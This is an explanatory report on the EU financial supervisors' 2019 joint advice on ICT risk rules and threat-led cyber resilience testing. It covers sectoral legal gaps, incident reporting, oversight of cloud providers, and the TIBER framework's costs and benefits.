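# The European Supervisory Authorities' 2019 joint advice on ICT risk management and cyber resilience testing

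## What did the Commission ask for in 2018, and what did it receive?

In March 2018 the European Commission, the EU's executive and the body that proposes its laws, asked the EU's three financial supervisory authorities for two pieces of joint advice about the computer systems on which banks, insurers and securities markets run. The authorities sent both on 10 April 2019. The ICT risk advice (JC 2019 26) concerns financial firms' legal duties to manage the risks of their information and communication technology. The testing advice (JC 2019 25) assesses the costs and benefits of a common European framework for testing firms' defences against cyberattack. In September 2020 the Commission proposed the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), a regulation that covers both subjects.

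### The three authorities and their Joint Committee

The European Supervisory Authorities (ESAs) are the European Banking Authority (EBA), which deals with banks and payment firms; the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA), which deals with insurers and workplace pension funds; and the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which deals with securities markets, including trading venues, clearing houses and credit-rating agencies. They date from the reforms after the financial crisis. According to the European Commission's *Regulatory process in financial services*, the EU turned three existing committees of national supervisors into independent authorities with more power.

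The ESAs mostly do not supervise firms themselves. A national regulator or the European Central Bank (ECB) does that, and EU law calls the responsible supervisor the competent authority. ESMA is a partial exception, since it directly supervises credit-rating agencies and trade repositories, which keep records of derivatives trades. The ESAs spend much of their effort getting the competent authorities to apply the same law in the same way. Their tools include guidelines, draft technical rules, peer reviews of national supervisors, and opinions to the EU institutions, as set out in Article 8 of *Regulation (EU) No 1093/2010 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2010), the EBA's founding act.

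Dividing supervision by sector makes it harder to deal with risks that cross sectors. The EU addresses this through the Joint Committee, where the chairs of the three ESAs meet to keep their work consistent. According to the EBA's *Joint Committee* page, the three chairs take turns leading it, changing each year, and the ESAs supply the staff. The ESAs' executive directors attend as observers, along with the Commission and the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors risks to the financial system as a whole.

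Technology is a clear case for such a forum because a bank and an insurer can rent computing power from the same cloud company, and an attacker who finds a flaw in widely used software can exploit it at either. In the ICT risk advice, the European Supervisory Authorities (2019) explained that they used the Joint Committee because many aspects of ICT risk and cybersecurity are cross-sectoral.

The law did not yet list cybersecurity among the committee's subjects. When the European Union (2010) set up the committee, it listed financial conglomerates, accounting, retail investment products and money laundering among the fields for cooperation. Lawmakers added cybersecurity in December 2019, in the amended text of the European Union's *Joint Bodies of the European Supervisory Authorities* (2020). But the words "in particular" before the original list left room for other subjects, so the ESAs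 could bring cybersecurity to the committee eight months before lawmakers added it.

The committee shared the decision with the Board of Supervisors of each ESA, on which the heads of the national supervisors vote. In the testing advice, the European Supervisory Authorities (2019) recorded that each board had adopted the text under its own rules of procedure. The three ESAs agreed on the main recommendations but allowed the details to differ by sector.

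### The levels of EU financial law

Much of the ICT risk advice depends on which level of EU financial law contains a requirement. The law has had distinct levels since 2001, when the EU endorsed the proposals of a committee led by the central banker Alexandre Lamfalussy.

Level 1 consists of the basic acts, which the European Parliament and the Council (the member states' governments) adopt on a proposal from the Commission. They include regulations, which apply directly throughout the EU, and directives, which each member state must write into its own law, often with local variations. At Level 2, the Commission adopts technical rules under powers that a Level 1 act gives it. The ESAs draft some of these rules, known as "technical standards". Level 3 includes the ESAs' guidelines, which the Brussels think tank CEPS (2025) groups with published questions and answers as tools for consistent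 application. Level 4 of the Lamfalussy scheme is the Commission's enforcement of the rules against national governments.

Insurance regulation exists at each of the first three levels. The Solvency II Directive requires insurers to have a sound system of governance and to manage the risks they face. A Commission delegated regulation also requires them to safeguard the security, integrity and confidentiality of their information. EIOPA's guidelines on governance set out what supervisors should expect in practice.

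Guidelines have less legal force than legislation. Under Article 16 of the EBA's founding regulation, supervisors and firms must "make every effort" to comply with them. A supervisor has two months to tell the EBA whether it will comply, and must give reasons if it won't. The EBA then publishes the fact that the supervisor won't comply. This procedure puts pressure on a reluctant supervisor but does not bind it.

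Technical standards and guidelines also depend on the Level 1 act. Article 10 bars technical standards from containing strategic decisions or policy choices, and guidelines are meant to ensure that existing law is applied uniformly. An ESA can write detailed guidelines on ICT security, but if the Level 1 act never mentions ICT, those guidelines rest on a general duty to manage risk, and a firm or national supervisor can dispute how much that duty requires. Only the Parliament and the Council can fix that. It therefore mattered that the Commission asked about guidelines and legislation separately in 2018.

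### The FinTech Action Plan

The European Commission made the requests in its *FinTech Action plan* of 8 March 2018. Most of the plan concerns ways to encourage FinTech, the Commission's term for technology-enabled innovation in financial services, from crowdfunding to blockchain. After a public consultation in 2017, the Commission had concluded that the case for broad new legislation was limited for the time being. It was most doubtful about taking no action on security. The European Parliament had called on it to make cybersecurity the plan's first priority, and in the plan's conclusion the Commission gave cybersecurity as an example of a key risk that might go unaddressed.

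The Commission saw cyber risk as a threat to financial stability, not just to the firms attacked. It argued that finance uses more digital technology than any other sector and attracts the most attacks, although it is also the best prepared, and that breaches erode the confidence markets depend on. It also argued that the threat crosses borders, while standards of basic precautions ("cyber hygiene") varied between countries and industries. On this point it drew on ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which had warned that attackers can use one vulnerable organisation to reach others or to compromise a supply chain.

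The Commission cited figures from IBM as evidence. In 2016 attackers targeted the financial sector 65 per cent more often than any other, and the number of records breached passed 200 million, up from just under 20 million the year before. These figures show that the sector was under heavy attack, but they are weaker evidence of a threat to stability, because they count attacks and exposed records, and the theft of customer data does not stop a payment system from working. To link breaches to instability, the Commission relied on its argument about confidence and dependence, but it offered no measurement of either.

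The Commission found that legislation on market infrastructures and payments already contained specific requirements for IT systems, while firms elsewhere had only general duties on operational risk or business continuity. It suspected gaps in the rules but wanted to study supervisory practice before filling them. It invited the ESAs to map, by the first quarter of 2019, how supervisors across the financial sector handled ICT security and governance. It also asked them to consider issuing guidelines, where appropriate, to make supervisory practices more alike and, "if necessary", to give it technical advice on whether legislation needed improving.

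Supervisors were increasingly running or requiring simulated cyberattacks on financial firms, and a bank active in several countries could face a separate testing regime in each. Firms and other respondents told the Commission that this multiplied costs and perhaps risks. They wanted authorities to rely on one another's results and protect the sensitive information in them. The Commission called the work then under way on TIBER-EU promising. The ECB published TIBER-EU, a voluntary European testing framework, two months later. The Commission also invited the ESAs to evaluate, by the fourth quarter of 2018, the costs and benefits of a coherent testing framework for "significant market participants and infrastructures" across the EU financial sector.

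The mapping exercise covered the whole financial sector, and the Commission left the ESAs to judge whether the law needed changing. The Commission also asked them to evaluate the idea of testing for significant firms only, but did not ask them to design it.

### What arrived on 10 April 2019

The ESAs delivered their advice on testing later than the Commission had first wanted. In ESMA's press release for both documents, *ESAs publish Joint Advice on Information and Communication Technology risk management*, the ESAs gave the deadline as "Q4 2018 (now Q1 2019)" and did not explain the extension. Both documents appeared ten days into the second quarter. During the same months, the ESAs had other work from the Commission's plan, including mapping licensing practices for innovative firms and reviewing whether guidelines on outsourcing to cloud companies were needed.

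The ESAs handled the Commission's request for guidelines separately from the joint advice. The EBA had already published draft guidelines on ICT and security risk management in December 2018, and EIOPA announced in the ICT risk advice that it would start work on its own guidelines during 2019. The joint advice therefore addressed the part of the request that the Commission had qualified with "if necessary", and in it the ESAs concluded that the legislation did need improving.

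Both documents are legally opinions. Each ESA acted under Article 34(1) of its founding regulation, together with Article 56, which provides for joint positions. Article 34(1) allows an ESA to give opinions to the Parliament, the Council and the Commission on any issue within its area of competence, on request or on its own initiative. It does not oblige the Commission to follow an opinion or reply to it.

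An ESA has more influence when it drafts a technical standard than when it gives an opinion. The Commission has three months to decide whether to endorse a draft standard. If it wants changes, it must send the draft back with its reasons, and the ESA has six weeks to submit a new version. The ESA must normally hold a public consultation and analyse costs and benefits before it submits a draft. Article 34(1) contains none of these steps for opinions. An opinion's influence depends only on its arguments and the standing of the supervisors who give it. The ESAs' advice still had practical importance because it was addressed to the Commission, which proposes Level 1 law and could put their suggestions before the Parliament and the Council.

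### The rules in force at the time

Two terms run through everything that follows. Operational risk, in EU banking law, is the risk of loss from inadequate or failed internal processes, people or systems, or from outside events. It takes in a rogue trader as well as a flood at head office. ICT risk is narrower: the risk of loss or disruption from failures of, or attacks on, information and communication technology. Under the EBA's *Guidelines on ICT Risk Assessment under the Supervisory Review and Evaluation process* (2017), bank supervisors assess ICT risk as a sub-category of operational risk, though they may score it separately where they judge it material. The EBA distinguishes five kinds:

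- availability and continuity risk, where systems or data fail and the bank cannot restore its services in time;
- security risk, meaning unauthorised access from inside or outside, cyberattacks included;
- change risk, where the bank cannot manage alterations to its systems in a timely and controlled way;
- data integrity risk, where data are incomplete, inaccurate or inconsistent between systems;
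- outsourcing risk, where reliance on an outside supplier, or on another company in the same group, harms the bank's performance or its risk management.

A cyberattack is therefore only one source of ICT risk. A botched software upgrade can halt a bank's payments with no attacker involved.

In April 2019 most EU financial law covered ICT risk only as part of operational risk, usually without naming it. A bank had to have robust governance and business continuity plans, and supervisors took these duties to cover its computers, but the main banking directive contained no explicit requirement on ICT. Payments law was more specific. The EU also had one cross-sector cybersecurity law, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/1148 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), or NIS Directive (for "network and information systems"). It required operators of essential services, in fields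 such as transport and banking, to take security measures and report significant incidents. In finance it covered only banks, trading venues and central counterparties (clearing houses that stand between buyer and seller), which left out insurers, payment institutions and fund managers. Even a bank had these duties only if its government had identified it as an operator of essential services, which governments had to do by 9 November 2018.

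EU lawmakers in 2016 did not expect the NIS Directive to be the main source of security requirements for finance. The directive's recitals describe operational risk as covering the security, integrity and resilience of network and information systems, and note that the requirements for those systems in banking and market infrastructure often exceeded the directive's own. The ESAs' review of sectoral legislation three years later tested how far this confidence in sectoral rules was justified across all of finance.

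### How the two documents fit together

Both documents cover the same firms, which the European Supervisory Authorities (ESAs) call "relevant entities". These are the financial institutions under the EBA's remit, insurers and reinsurers under EIOPA's, and financial market participants under ESMA's. The ESAs gave priority to the ICT risk advice. They wrote in it that their legislative improvements would help ensure that firms take specific action to manage and mitigate ICT risks, and they called this "a necessary foundation for any cyber resilience testing framework".

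The reasons for putting basic requirements before testing are practical. The testing advice deals with threat-led penetration testing, a controlled attack on a firm's live systems that imitates real attackers. The European Supervisory Authorities pointed out that a firm that has not yet dealt with its known weaknesses will learn from such an attack only what it already knows. The test is also expensive, and the firm bears most of the cost. A test is of little use, too, unless the firm's governance gives someone the responsibility and the means to act on the result. The Commission had originally scheduled the work in the opposite order, with the evaluation of testing due at the end of 2018 and the map of basic requirements a quarter later.

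## What gaps did the authorities find in the rules on ICT risk, and how did they propose to fill them?

Each ESA reviewed the legislation in its own sector and asked national supervisors how they dealt with ICT risk, to find out how far EU law already contained the basic requirements that cyber resilience testing depends on. All three found general duties to manage operational risk but few explicit references to technology. The EBA asked for new articles in two directives, EIOPA preferred to write guidelines under existing law, and ESMA wanted references to cybersecurity added to the acts that lacked them. The ESAs also made two joint proposals, one on incident reporting and one on the technology companies that supply the financial sector.

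### Banking and payments

The Capital Requirements Directive (CRD) is the main law on how banks must run themselves. The European Supervisory Authorities found that it covers ICT implicitly, through two articles. Article 74 requires robust governance, including effective processes to identify, manage, monitor and report risks. Article 85 requires policies on operational risk, together with contingency and business continuity plans for severe disruption. Neither article sets out how often a bank should back up its data or who should approve a software change.

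The revised Payment Services Directive (PSD2) comes closer. Under Article 5, a company applying for a licence as a payment institution must submit a security policy document with a detailed risk assessment. The document must show how the company's controls ensure a high level of technical security, including for the software and IT systems of any firm it outsources work to. Article 95 requires all payment service providers to manage their "operational and security risks" and to send their supervisor an updated assessment at least once a year. Under Article 96, they must report major incidents without undue delay. Even Article 95 does not refer to ICT by name, but the EBA took it to cover ICT because the directive deals with electronic payments.

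Banks also count as payment service providers, but only for their payment services. Suppose a bank makes mortgage loans and also handles its customers' transfers. If attackers shut down the transfer system, explicit rules apply: the bank must already have had security controls and an incident procedure in place, and it must report a major incident. If the same attackers shut down the system that processes mortgage applications, only the general duties in CRD apply, even though the two systems may well share a data centre and a security team. The NIS Directive may add its own duties. The EBA called this fragmentation.

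The EBA also drew on a 2017 assessment of how supervisors handled cybersecurity and on consultations with its working groups, but the advice gives no results from either, so the EBA's case depends on the wording of the directives.

The EBA proposed to fill these gaps by adding articles on "operational resilience" to both CRD and PSD2, meaning a firm's ability to continue its services through a disruption and limit the harm to others. The concept is based on the assumption that some ICT failures and breaches are inevitable, so a firm needs to prepare for them as well as try to prevent them. The articles would set out principles on governance and internal controls and leave the detail to the EBA. They would also need to take account of the Basel Committee's work on the same subject, as it is the global standard-setter for bank supervision.

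The CRD already required the EBA to issue guidelines on governance in general. The EBA wanted an explicit mandate covering operational resilience and ICT and security risk, to give its guidelines a firmer legal basis. It also wanted the power to draft binding technical standards on the subject if the Commission asked for them, as it already could under PSD2.

The new articles would also have settled whether banking law or the NIS Directive took precedence. The NIS Directive gives way to EU sectoral rules that are at least equivalent to its own, but it is hard to claim equivalence for a banking directive that never mentions ICT. The EBA argued that explicit articles would make it clear that banking law came first, even for banks subject to the NIS Directive.

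### Insurance

Insurance law was a little more explicit, because of the information security duty in the delegated regulation under Solvency II. Solvency II also requires each insurer to carry out an "own risk and solvency assessment" of the risks it faces and the capital it needs to cover them. EIOPA considered this assessment particularly important for ICT because the operational risk part of the standard capital formula is less sensitive to actual risks than the other parts, so an insurer with poor security may need to correct for this. EIOPA expected insurers to include ICT risk in the assessment, but only if they judged it material.

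EIOPA was more critical of its own guidelines on governance. They mention IT systems once, as a support for managing operational risk, and otherwise deal with ICT only through a general guideline on contingency plans. EIOPA concluded that they gave no guidance on elements widely seen as vital to ICT security.

The European Supervisory Authorities also published the results of a survey that EIOPA had sent to every country in the European Economic Area (the EU and three of its neighbours). Of the 28 supervisors who replied, 22 had national legislation or guidance on ICT security and governance. EIOPA called these "local rules" in the main text, but explained in the annex that they ranged from brochures to acts of parliament. In nine of the 22 countries, the rules were only guidance. The others required insurers to comply, or combined compliance with a duty to explain.

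Most of the national texts covered IT strategy, risk and security management, operations and outside suppliers. Only slightly more than half covered topics such as staff training, software patches and malware protection. None covered using metrics to compare firms' cyber resilience. Supervision varied even more. Some authorities did no supervision specific to ICT, others carried out on-site inspections, and some had no specialist staff for ICT supervision.

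EIOPA also asked supervisors how urgent additional legislation was. Ten called it a priority or a high priority, seven called it a low priority, and 11 gave no answer. The ten were a majority of those who expressed a view, but only just over a third of the 28 respondents. EIOPA nevertheless concluded that the field would "greatly benefit from more harmonisation". The survey shows differences between countries, but it is weaker evidence that those differences did harm. EIOPA itself described the national requirements as quite similar and did not report any insurer or customer who had suffered from the variation.

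EIOPA argued that insurers needed their own guidance because their risks differ from those of banks. Insurers hold detailed personal data, for example on health and housing, which attracts criminals. Agents and brokers often have access to an insurer's databases, and many insurers outsource their entire IT infrastructure. But an interruption usually does less damage at an insurer than at a bank. EIOPA saw no systemic risk if an insurer could not pay claims for a week, though it acknowledged that individual customers would suffer. It thought this lower impact applied especially to life and health insurers, since a company that sells short-term cover can lose business as soon as its systems go down.

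EIOPA planned to base its new guidelines on Solvency II as it stood, and to follow them with a chapter on ICT in its handbook for supervisors. It argued that guidelines could keep up with changing practice and leave room for national differences. It considered insurance law a sound baseline and consistent with CRD. This is in tension with the EBA's finding, in the same document, that CRD needed new articles. EIOPA addressed this by adding that if CRD gained an article on operational resilience, lawmakers should consider a similar one for Solvency II.

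### Securities markets

ESMA set out its evidence in a large table, Table C1, in which it put six questions to the laws on nine kinds of firm. It looked at both the basic acts and the Commission's technical rules. The answers to four of the questions, in shortened form, were:

| Kind of firm | Specific cybersecurity requirements? | General rule on operational risk that may cover ICT? | Incident reporting that could cover cyber incidents? | Rules that may address reliance on a few suppliers? |
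|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managers of alternative funds, such as hedge funds | No | Yes, general | No | Somewhat |
| Managers of UCITS, the standard EU retail funds | No | Yes, general | No | Somewhat |
| Investment firms | No | Yes, general | No | Yes |
| Data reporting services providers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Outsourcing rules only |
| Trading venues | Yes | Yes | Not specific | Outsourcing rules only |
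| Central securities depositories | Yes | Yes | Not specific | Yes, general |
| Central counterparties | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, general |
| Trade repositories | No | Yes | No | No |
| Credit-rating agencies | No | No | No | Yes |

The first column shows specific cybersecurity requirements for four of the nine. All four provide market infrastructure, including data reporting services providers, which publish trades or report them to supervisors, and central securities depositories, which record who owns securities. The five without such requirements include trade repositories and rating agencies, the two kinds of firm that ESMA supervises directly. Trade repositories did have to keep their systems "reliable and secure" and maintain back-up facilities. Rating agencies needed effective safeguards for their information processing systems, but no rule on operational risk applied to them.

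ESMA also examined vocabulary and governance. It found relevant terms in every act, although it counted phrases as broad as "business continuity". The acts referred to the same thing variously as "information systems", "information technology systems" and "information processing systems". All nine kinds of firm had governance duties, but none of these duties referred specifically to ICT or cybersecurity.

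The advice is inconsistent on incident reporting. In footnote 24, the European Supervisory Authorities (ESAs) stated that the main securities laws contained no specific requirement to report cyber incidents, and only a general one for central securities depositories. Yet in the table, ESMA answered "Yes" for data reporting services providers. Delegated Regulation 2017/571 supports that answer. It requires these providers to notify their supervisor promptly of any breach of their physical or electronic security, send an incident report and tell the clients affected. The duty also covers physical breaches such as a burglary at a data centre, so perhaps the ESAs did not regard it as specific to cyber incidents, but it plainly includes them.

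The table also understates the law in places. ESMA found no specific reporting requirement for trading venues, but the rules on EUR-Lex require them to promptly report any misuse of their systems or unauthorised access to their supervisor. ESMA answered "No" for investment firms on both security and reporting, although some already had both duties. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires firms that trade by algorithm to report material security breaches and carry out penetration tests every year. The gap was therefore narrower than the advice suggested, but it remained wide for fund managers and for central counterparties, whose failure could do great damage.

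In its guidelines of February 2019, ESMA told rating agencies to report IT and security incidents that affected their rating business, although the regulation on rating agencies did not require them to. ESMA wanted a clear legislative basis for this reporting.

National practice varied here too. ESMA found that guidance on cybersecurity was mandatory in some countries and voluntary in others, and that supervisors relied on many different international standards, but it gave no figures. It proposed adding specific references to cybersecurity, in consistent terms, to the laws that lacked them, and introducing reporting duties for firms that had none. ESMA cautioned that new rules should not stop firms from using established security frameworks, such as the one from the US standards agency NIST. It also said the Commission should check what other laws already required, since some fund managers,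 for instance, were also subject to banking rules.

### Incident reporting

The joint proposal on incident reporting addressed the problem of too many reporting schemes. If a fraud at a bank exposes personal data, the bank may have to report it under both PSD2 and the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. If the incident also disrupts an essential service, the NIS Directive may require another notification. The deadlines, forms, definitions and receiving authorities can all differ, and the bank has to deal with them while trying to contain the incident.

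The European Supervisory Authorities advised against removing any reporting requirement, because each scheme serves a different purpose. They proposed clarifying overlapping provisions and standardising templates, terms and deadlines where possible. They suggested that the Commission could help develop the common templates and terms, and explore ways for financial authorities to share the reports they receive, within the limits of confidentiality.

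This would make each report easier to write, but a bank might still have to write several about one incident. Sharing reports between authorities could reduce the number more, but the ESAs only suggested exploring this option. They also did not estimate the cost of the existing duplication. ESMA's request for new reporting duties would probably lead to more reports, although mostly from firms that sent none.

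### Critical third-party providers

The European Supervisory Authorities were concerned that a few large cloud companies served most of the EU financial sector, and that a serious breach at one of them could disrupt many firms at once. A financial firm can check its own cloud supplier, negotiate a contract and plan for a failure, but it cannot easily find out how many other firms depend on the same supplier.

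The ESAs found no provision in the main financial laws that specifically addressed this concentration. ESMA answered "Yes" for investment firms and rating agencies on the basis of ordinary outsourcing rules, but noted that such rules for trading venues did not deal with concentration. The ESAs also wrote in a footnote that the regulation on central counterparties and trade repositories contained no applicable requirement, although ESMA had listed several general ones for central counterparties. The main finding still holds, because requiring each firm to manage its own suppliers does not make anyone responsible for the sector's combined dependence on them.

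Existing arrangements partly addressed the risks from outside suppliers. In its outsourcing guidelines, the EBA told supervisors to look out for concentrations at single providers. Insurers had to notify their supervisor before outsourcing an important function, and the supervisor could inspect the supplier's premises. Central banks already oversaw SWIFT, the network that carries payment messages between banks, which gave the ESAs a precedent for overseeing a supplier that is not a bank.

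The ESAs proposed that the Commission consider a legislative framework for overseeing critical third-party providers. The law would have to define "critical", say which of a provider's activities it covered, and name the responsible authority, which could be national, European or both. Financial firms would remain responsible for their own risks. The ESAs did not propose full supervision of the providers, and they left open what oversight would involve until the Commission had responded. This proposal is the most consequential in the advice and the least developed. The ESAs did not discuss what an authority could do if a cloud company refused to fix a weakness. They called for international cooperation but did not otherwise explain how an authority would deal with a company based outside the EU.

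### The limits of the evidence

The ESAs examined legal texts and supervisors' answers but did not collect data on incidents or losses, so they could not show that firms under vague rules suffered more failures than firms under explicit ones. In principle, they could have compared, for example, insurers in the 22 countries that had rules or guidance with insurers in the other six, or banks' payment systems with their lending systems. Without such comparisons, the claim that clearer law leads to better security is reasonable but untested. The document's most striking figure, that outside attackers had compromised close to 95 per cent of company networks, comes from unnamed "researchers" and is not specific to finance.

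Better data were hard to obtain. EIOPA (2019) published a separate report on insurers' cyber risk that September. According to the trade publication Captive International (2019), the report drew on answers from 41 large insurance groups in 12 countries and called for common standards for collecting data on cyber incidents and losses, so that insurers could price the cyber cover they sell. The ESAs' proposal for common reporting templates would have helped produce such data.

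Lawmakers could see from the legal review, without loss figures, that similar firms, and even different departments of one firm, had different duties for no reason connected with their technology.

### The guidelines of 2019 and 2020

Two of the authorities acted before new legislation was in place. In November 2019 the EBA completed guidelines it had begun work on before the advice. The *Guidelines on ICT and security risk management* (EBA, 2019) extended security guidelines that had applied only to payment services to all the activities of banks and investment firms. The new guidelines took effect on 30 June 2020 (EBA, 2019). For the bank in the earlier example, this meant the mortgage system came under much the same expectations as the transfer system.

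The guidelines supplied much of the detail missing from CRD. A bank should have an ICT strategy in line with its business strategy, and a control function for ICT risk that is separate from the people who run the systems. It should keep an up-to-date map of its business functions and the information they depend on, classify them by how critical they are, and test its recovery plans. The EBA warned that ordinary recovery arrangements can make some cyberattacks worse by spreading malicious software to the back-ups. But it issued the guidelines without the explicit mandate it had asked for in April. For banks' activities other than payments, they still rested on the general governance duty in Article 74.

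EIOPA followed in October 2020 with 25 guidelines, which applied from 1 July 2021. In *Guidelines on information and communication technology security and governance* (2020), it cited the joint advice and the survey as reasons for acting. It made an insurer's board responsible for the ICT strategy and the system for managing ICT risk, and asked for regular audits by people with the necessary expertise. Insurers could apply the guidelines in proportion to the scale and complexity of their risks.

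DORA has since replaced most of this work. EIOPA (2024) announced in December 2024 that it would withdraw its guidelines because DORA fully covered their aims and provisions, and it did so when DORA began to apply on 17 January 2025. The EBA (2025) deleted seven of the eight sections of its guidelines. It kept the section on payment firms' dealings with their customers because DORA has no equivalent. That section includes letting customers switch off particular payment functions and sending them payment alerts.

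The change left a few payment providers outside both sets of rules. DORA excludes post office giro institutions, which offer payment services through the postal system in some countries. The EBA counted 11 of them, only one of which had a sizeable share of its national market. It let national supervisors decide whether to keep the old requirements for them.

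## Did the authorities think a common EU testing framework was worth its cost?

In the testing advice, the European Supervisory Authorities concluded that the benefits of a common EU framework for testing cyber defences would outweigh its costs. They also called it "premature" to pursue a specific framework at that stage, because some financial firms had much weaker basic defences than others. These conclusions are compatible, but the evidence that the benefits would outweigh the costs was thin, and the case for waiting applied more to the sector as a whole than to the significant firms the Commission had asked about.

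The ESAs considered only threat-led penetration testing (TLPT), the most advanced kind of cyber testing. They thought that firms should handle the basic tests themselves and that EU coordination could help most with TLPT. They left disaster recovery tests and crisis exercises out of the advice.

### How a threat-led test works

In an ordinary penetration test, specialists spend a few weeks looking for weaknesses in a particular system. The firm's defenders know about the test and help set its limits. TLPT, also called red team testing, takes months, and the defenders do not know about it. Kleijmeer, Prenio and Yong (2019), in *Varying shades of red*, explained that ordinary penetration tests concentrate on protection, while a red team test also examines how well a firm detects and responds to an attack. The testers may try to deceive staff or enter buildings as well as break into software.

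The white team plans and controls the test. It is kept very small, typically the head of information security, an expert and a board member, and nobody else at the firm knows about the test. The red team carries out the attack. The blue team is everyone else at the firm, especially the security staff who have to detect and stop the attack. Before the attack, intelligence specialists study who might target the firm and how. They work separately from the red team because testers may otherwise favour the methods they already know, according to *Lessons Learned and Evolving Practices of the TIBER Framework for Resilience Testing*, by two Dutch central bank officials (Hielkema and Kleijmeer, 2019).

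Suppose a bank wants to know whether an intruder could take over the system that releases its largest payments. The white team makes access to that system a "flag", a target for the red team. Under the ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2018), the red team would have roughly 10 to 12 weeks. If the bank's outer defences hold, the white team can let the red team in and record that it did so, because a real attacker could spend far longer getting in and the bank still needs to know how its inner defences perform. If the blue team notices the attack and is about to call the police, the white team steps in. It can also halt the test if a system is in danger.

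After the test, the red and blue teams replay the attack step by step, comparing what the attackers did with the defenders' alerts and responses. The bank might find that its software flagged the intrusion on the second day but nobody followed up. The bank doesn't pass or fail the test, but it does draw up a plan to fix the problems found.

TLPT suits only firms with well-developed basic defences, because a test adds little when a firm has yet to fix its known weaknesses. The ESAs also warned firms against using it as a substitute for other checks.

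### TIBER-NL and TIBER-EU

The main EU model for these tests began in the Netherlands. De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), the Dutch central bank, learned from CBEST, a British scheme dating from 2014, and in 2016 started its own programme, now called TIBER-NL (from "Threat Intelligence-based Ethical Red Teaming"). British authorities ran CBEST as supervisors and expected firms to comply, whereas DNB made participation voluntary, partly to show that it trusted the firms. DNB also had to deal with a worry that weaknesses found in a test would lead to immediate supervisory measures, and a bank with that worry has a reason to prefer an easy test.

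DNB therefore kept the TIBER team apart from its supervisors. According to the European Supervisory Authorities, supervisors helped to check the scope of each test and afterwards received a summary, but could read the full report only on the firm's premises. They then monitored whether the firm fixed the problems. DNB itself took part in the pilot round of tests. By October 2019, according to Hielkema and Kleijmeer, every institution that the Dutch authorities classed as critical financial infrastructure had undergone a test, and DNB was extending the programme to large insurers and pension institutions.

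The ECB and the national central banks developed TIBER-EU from the Dutch and British schemes and published it in May 2018. Each authority could decide whether to adopt it, and whether to make tests compulsory for its firms. Authorities that adopted it had to keep certain core elements, such as using outside testers and testing live systems. These shared elements allowed an authority in one country to accept a test overseen by an authority in another, which is known as mutual recognition.

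The ECB gave the example of a firm with its head office in Germany and important business in the Netherlands and Belgium. The three countries' authorities could run a joint test, or the Dutch and Belgian authorities could rely on a German one. For the German test to be recognised, the firm's board and the outside companies would sign a statement that the test had met the mandatory requirements, and the German authority would confirm that it had overseen the test. The Dutch and Belgian authorities would receive a summary without the technical details of the firm's weaknesses.

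By April 2019 the Netherlands, Denmark, Belgium, Ireland and the ECB, as overseer of market infrastructure, had adopted TIBER-EU or were adopting it. Testing was much less common elsewhere. Most supervisors who responded to an EBA survey in September 2017 said they had not carried out penetration tests on the firms they regulated. The costly duplication that the ESAs wanted to prevent was therefore still mostly a future risk.

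### Benefits and risks

The European Supervisory Authorities compared a common testing framework with separate national approaches. Their argument for a common framework relied heavily on mutual recognition, under which a bank active in several countries could take one test instead of several, and supervisors could rely on one another's assessments. They also expected common requirements to create a single EU market for testing companies, which would raise quality and lower prices.

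Another benefit was that supervisors could share lessons from the tests. If banks in three countries fell for the same kind of deceptive email, supervisors could warn the rest. The ESAs wanted them to share only general findings and remedies. Firms would keep the detailed reports, and nobody would build a central database of weaknesses, which would itself be a valuable target. Kleijmeer and colleagues were more cautious about what firms would do with the lessons, since most may already struggle to fix the problems found in their own tests, let alone those found in other firms' tests.

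The ESAs also expected testing to draw more attention from boards of directors, since directors can see what is at stake when testers reach the firm's most valuable systems. Any well-run TLPT can have this effect, even under a national scheme, so this benefit strengthens the case for a common framework only if the framework leads to tests that would not otherwise take place.

Most of the risks likewise come from testing itself. A test attack on live systems can cause an outage, and information about weaknesses can leak. A good result is valid only at the time of the test, because a new method of attack may appear a week later. The ESAs acknowledged that these risks would exist even without a common framework.

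A common framework could worsen a shortage of testers. If many firms had to commission tests at once, there might not be enough skilled and reliable people to carry them out. Strict entry requirements would exclude some capable companies and might leave the work to a few large ones, but lax requirements would allow less competent testers to work on live payment systems. Dutch firms had already told the ESAs that the top end of the market was small and that testing quality varied.

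The ESAs hoped that a single market would increase the supply of testers. A few of the authorities that Kleijmeer and colleagues consulted expected the shortage to be temporary, because companies would start offering tests once rules created demand for them, as had happened in the United Kingdom. But the financial sector might then draw specialists away from telecommunications and energy, on which it depends.

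### The evidence on cost

The ESAs' figures for firms came from an EBA survey of selected banks and banking federations in January and February 2019. Ten replied, and only four of them had taken part in TLPT. The ESAs acknowledged that the results were not representative and that other parts of the financial sector might differ.

Two respondents could face up to two tests a year, and one could face three. Firms with operations outside the EU might need one to three more. Dutch firms thought no firm should take a TIBER-NL test more than once every two to three years. At three tests a year, a bank would take six to nine in that time. These figures are for tests that supervisors might demand, and the ESAs did not report how many duplicate tests any bank had actually taken.

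Seven respondents estimated how many internal staff they would need, and their answers ranged from 1 to 50 full-time staff per test, or 0.1 to 5 per cent of their ICT staff. Since only four respondents had taken part in TLPT, at least three of these seven had no such experience. The ESAs did not say how long the staff would be needed, so the estimates cannot be converted into a cost.

Only three respondents could separate the overall cost of testing from the rest of their spending. They put it at 0.1 to 0.3 per cent of their ICT budgets. This suggests that large banks can afford the tests, although the true cost may be higher once the time of legal, risk and business staff is included. The ESAs gave no amounts in euros.

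For the cost to public authorities, the ESAs used DNB's experience. The last row of this table divides the number of tests by the number of staff:

| | Smaller programme | Larger programme |
|---|---|---|
| Firms covered | 15 | 30 |
| Tests a year | 6–7 | 12–15 |
| Full-time staff | 3–4 | 8–9 |
| Tests a year per staff member | 1.5–2.3 | 1.3–1.9 |

DNB made no clear saving from scale. At the midpoints of the ranges, each member of staff handled about 1.9 tests a year in the smaller programme and 1.6 in the larger one. The ranges overlap, and the larger team included a policy specialist and one or two people working on threat intelligence, so the figures do not show that growth made the programme less efficient. But they also give no reason to expect a large European team to oversee each test more cheaply than a national one. Savings would have to come from elsewhere, mainly from avoiding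 duplicate tests, though some could come from buying threat intelligence jointly. DNB found in its pilot that preparing general threat intelligence centrally, instead of afresh for each test, reduced firms' costs.

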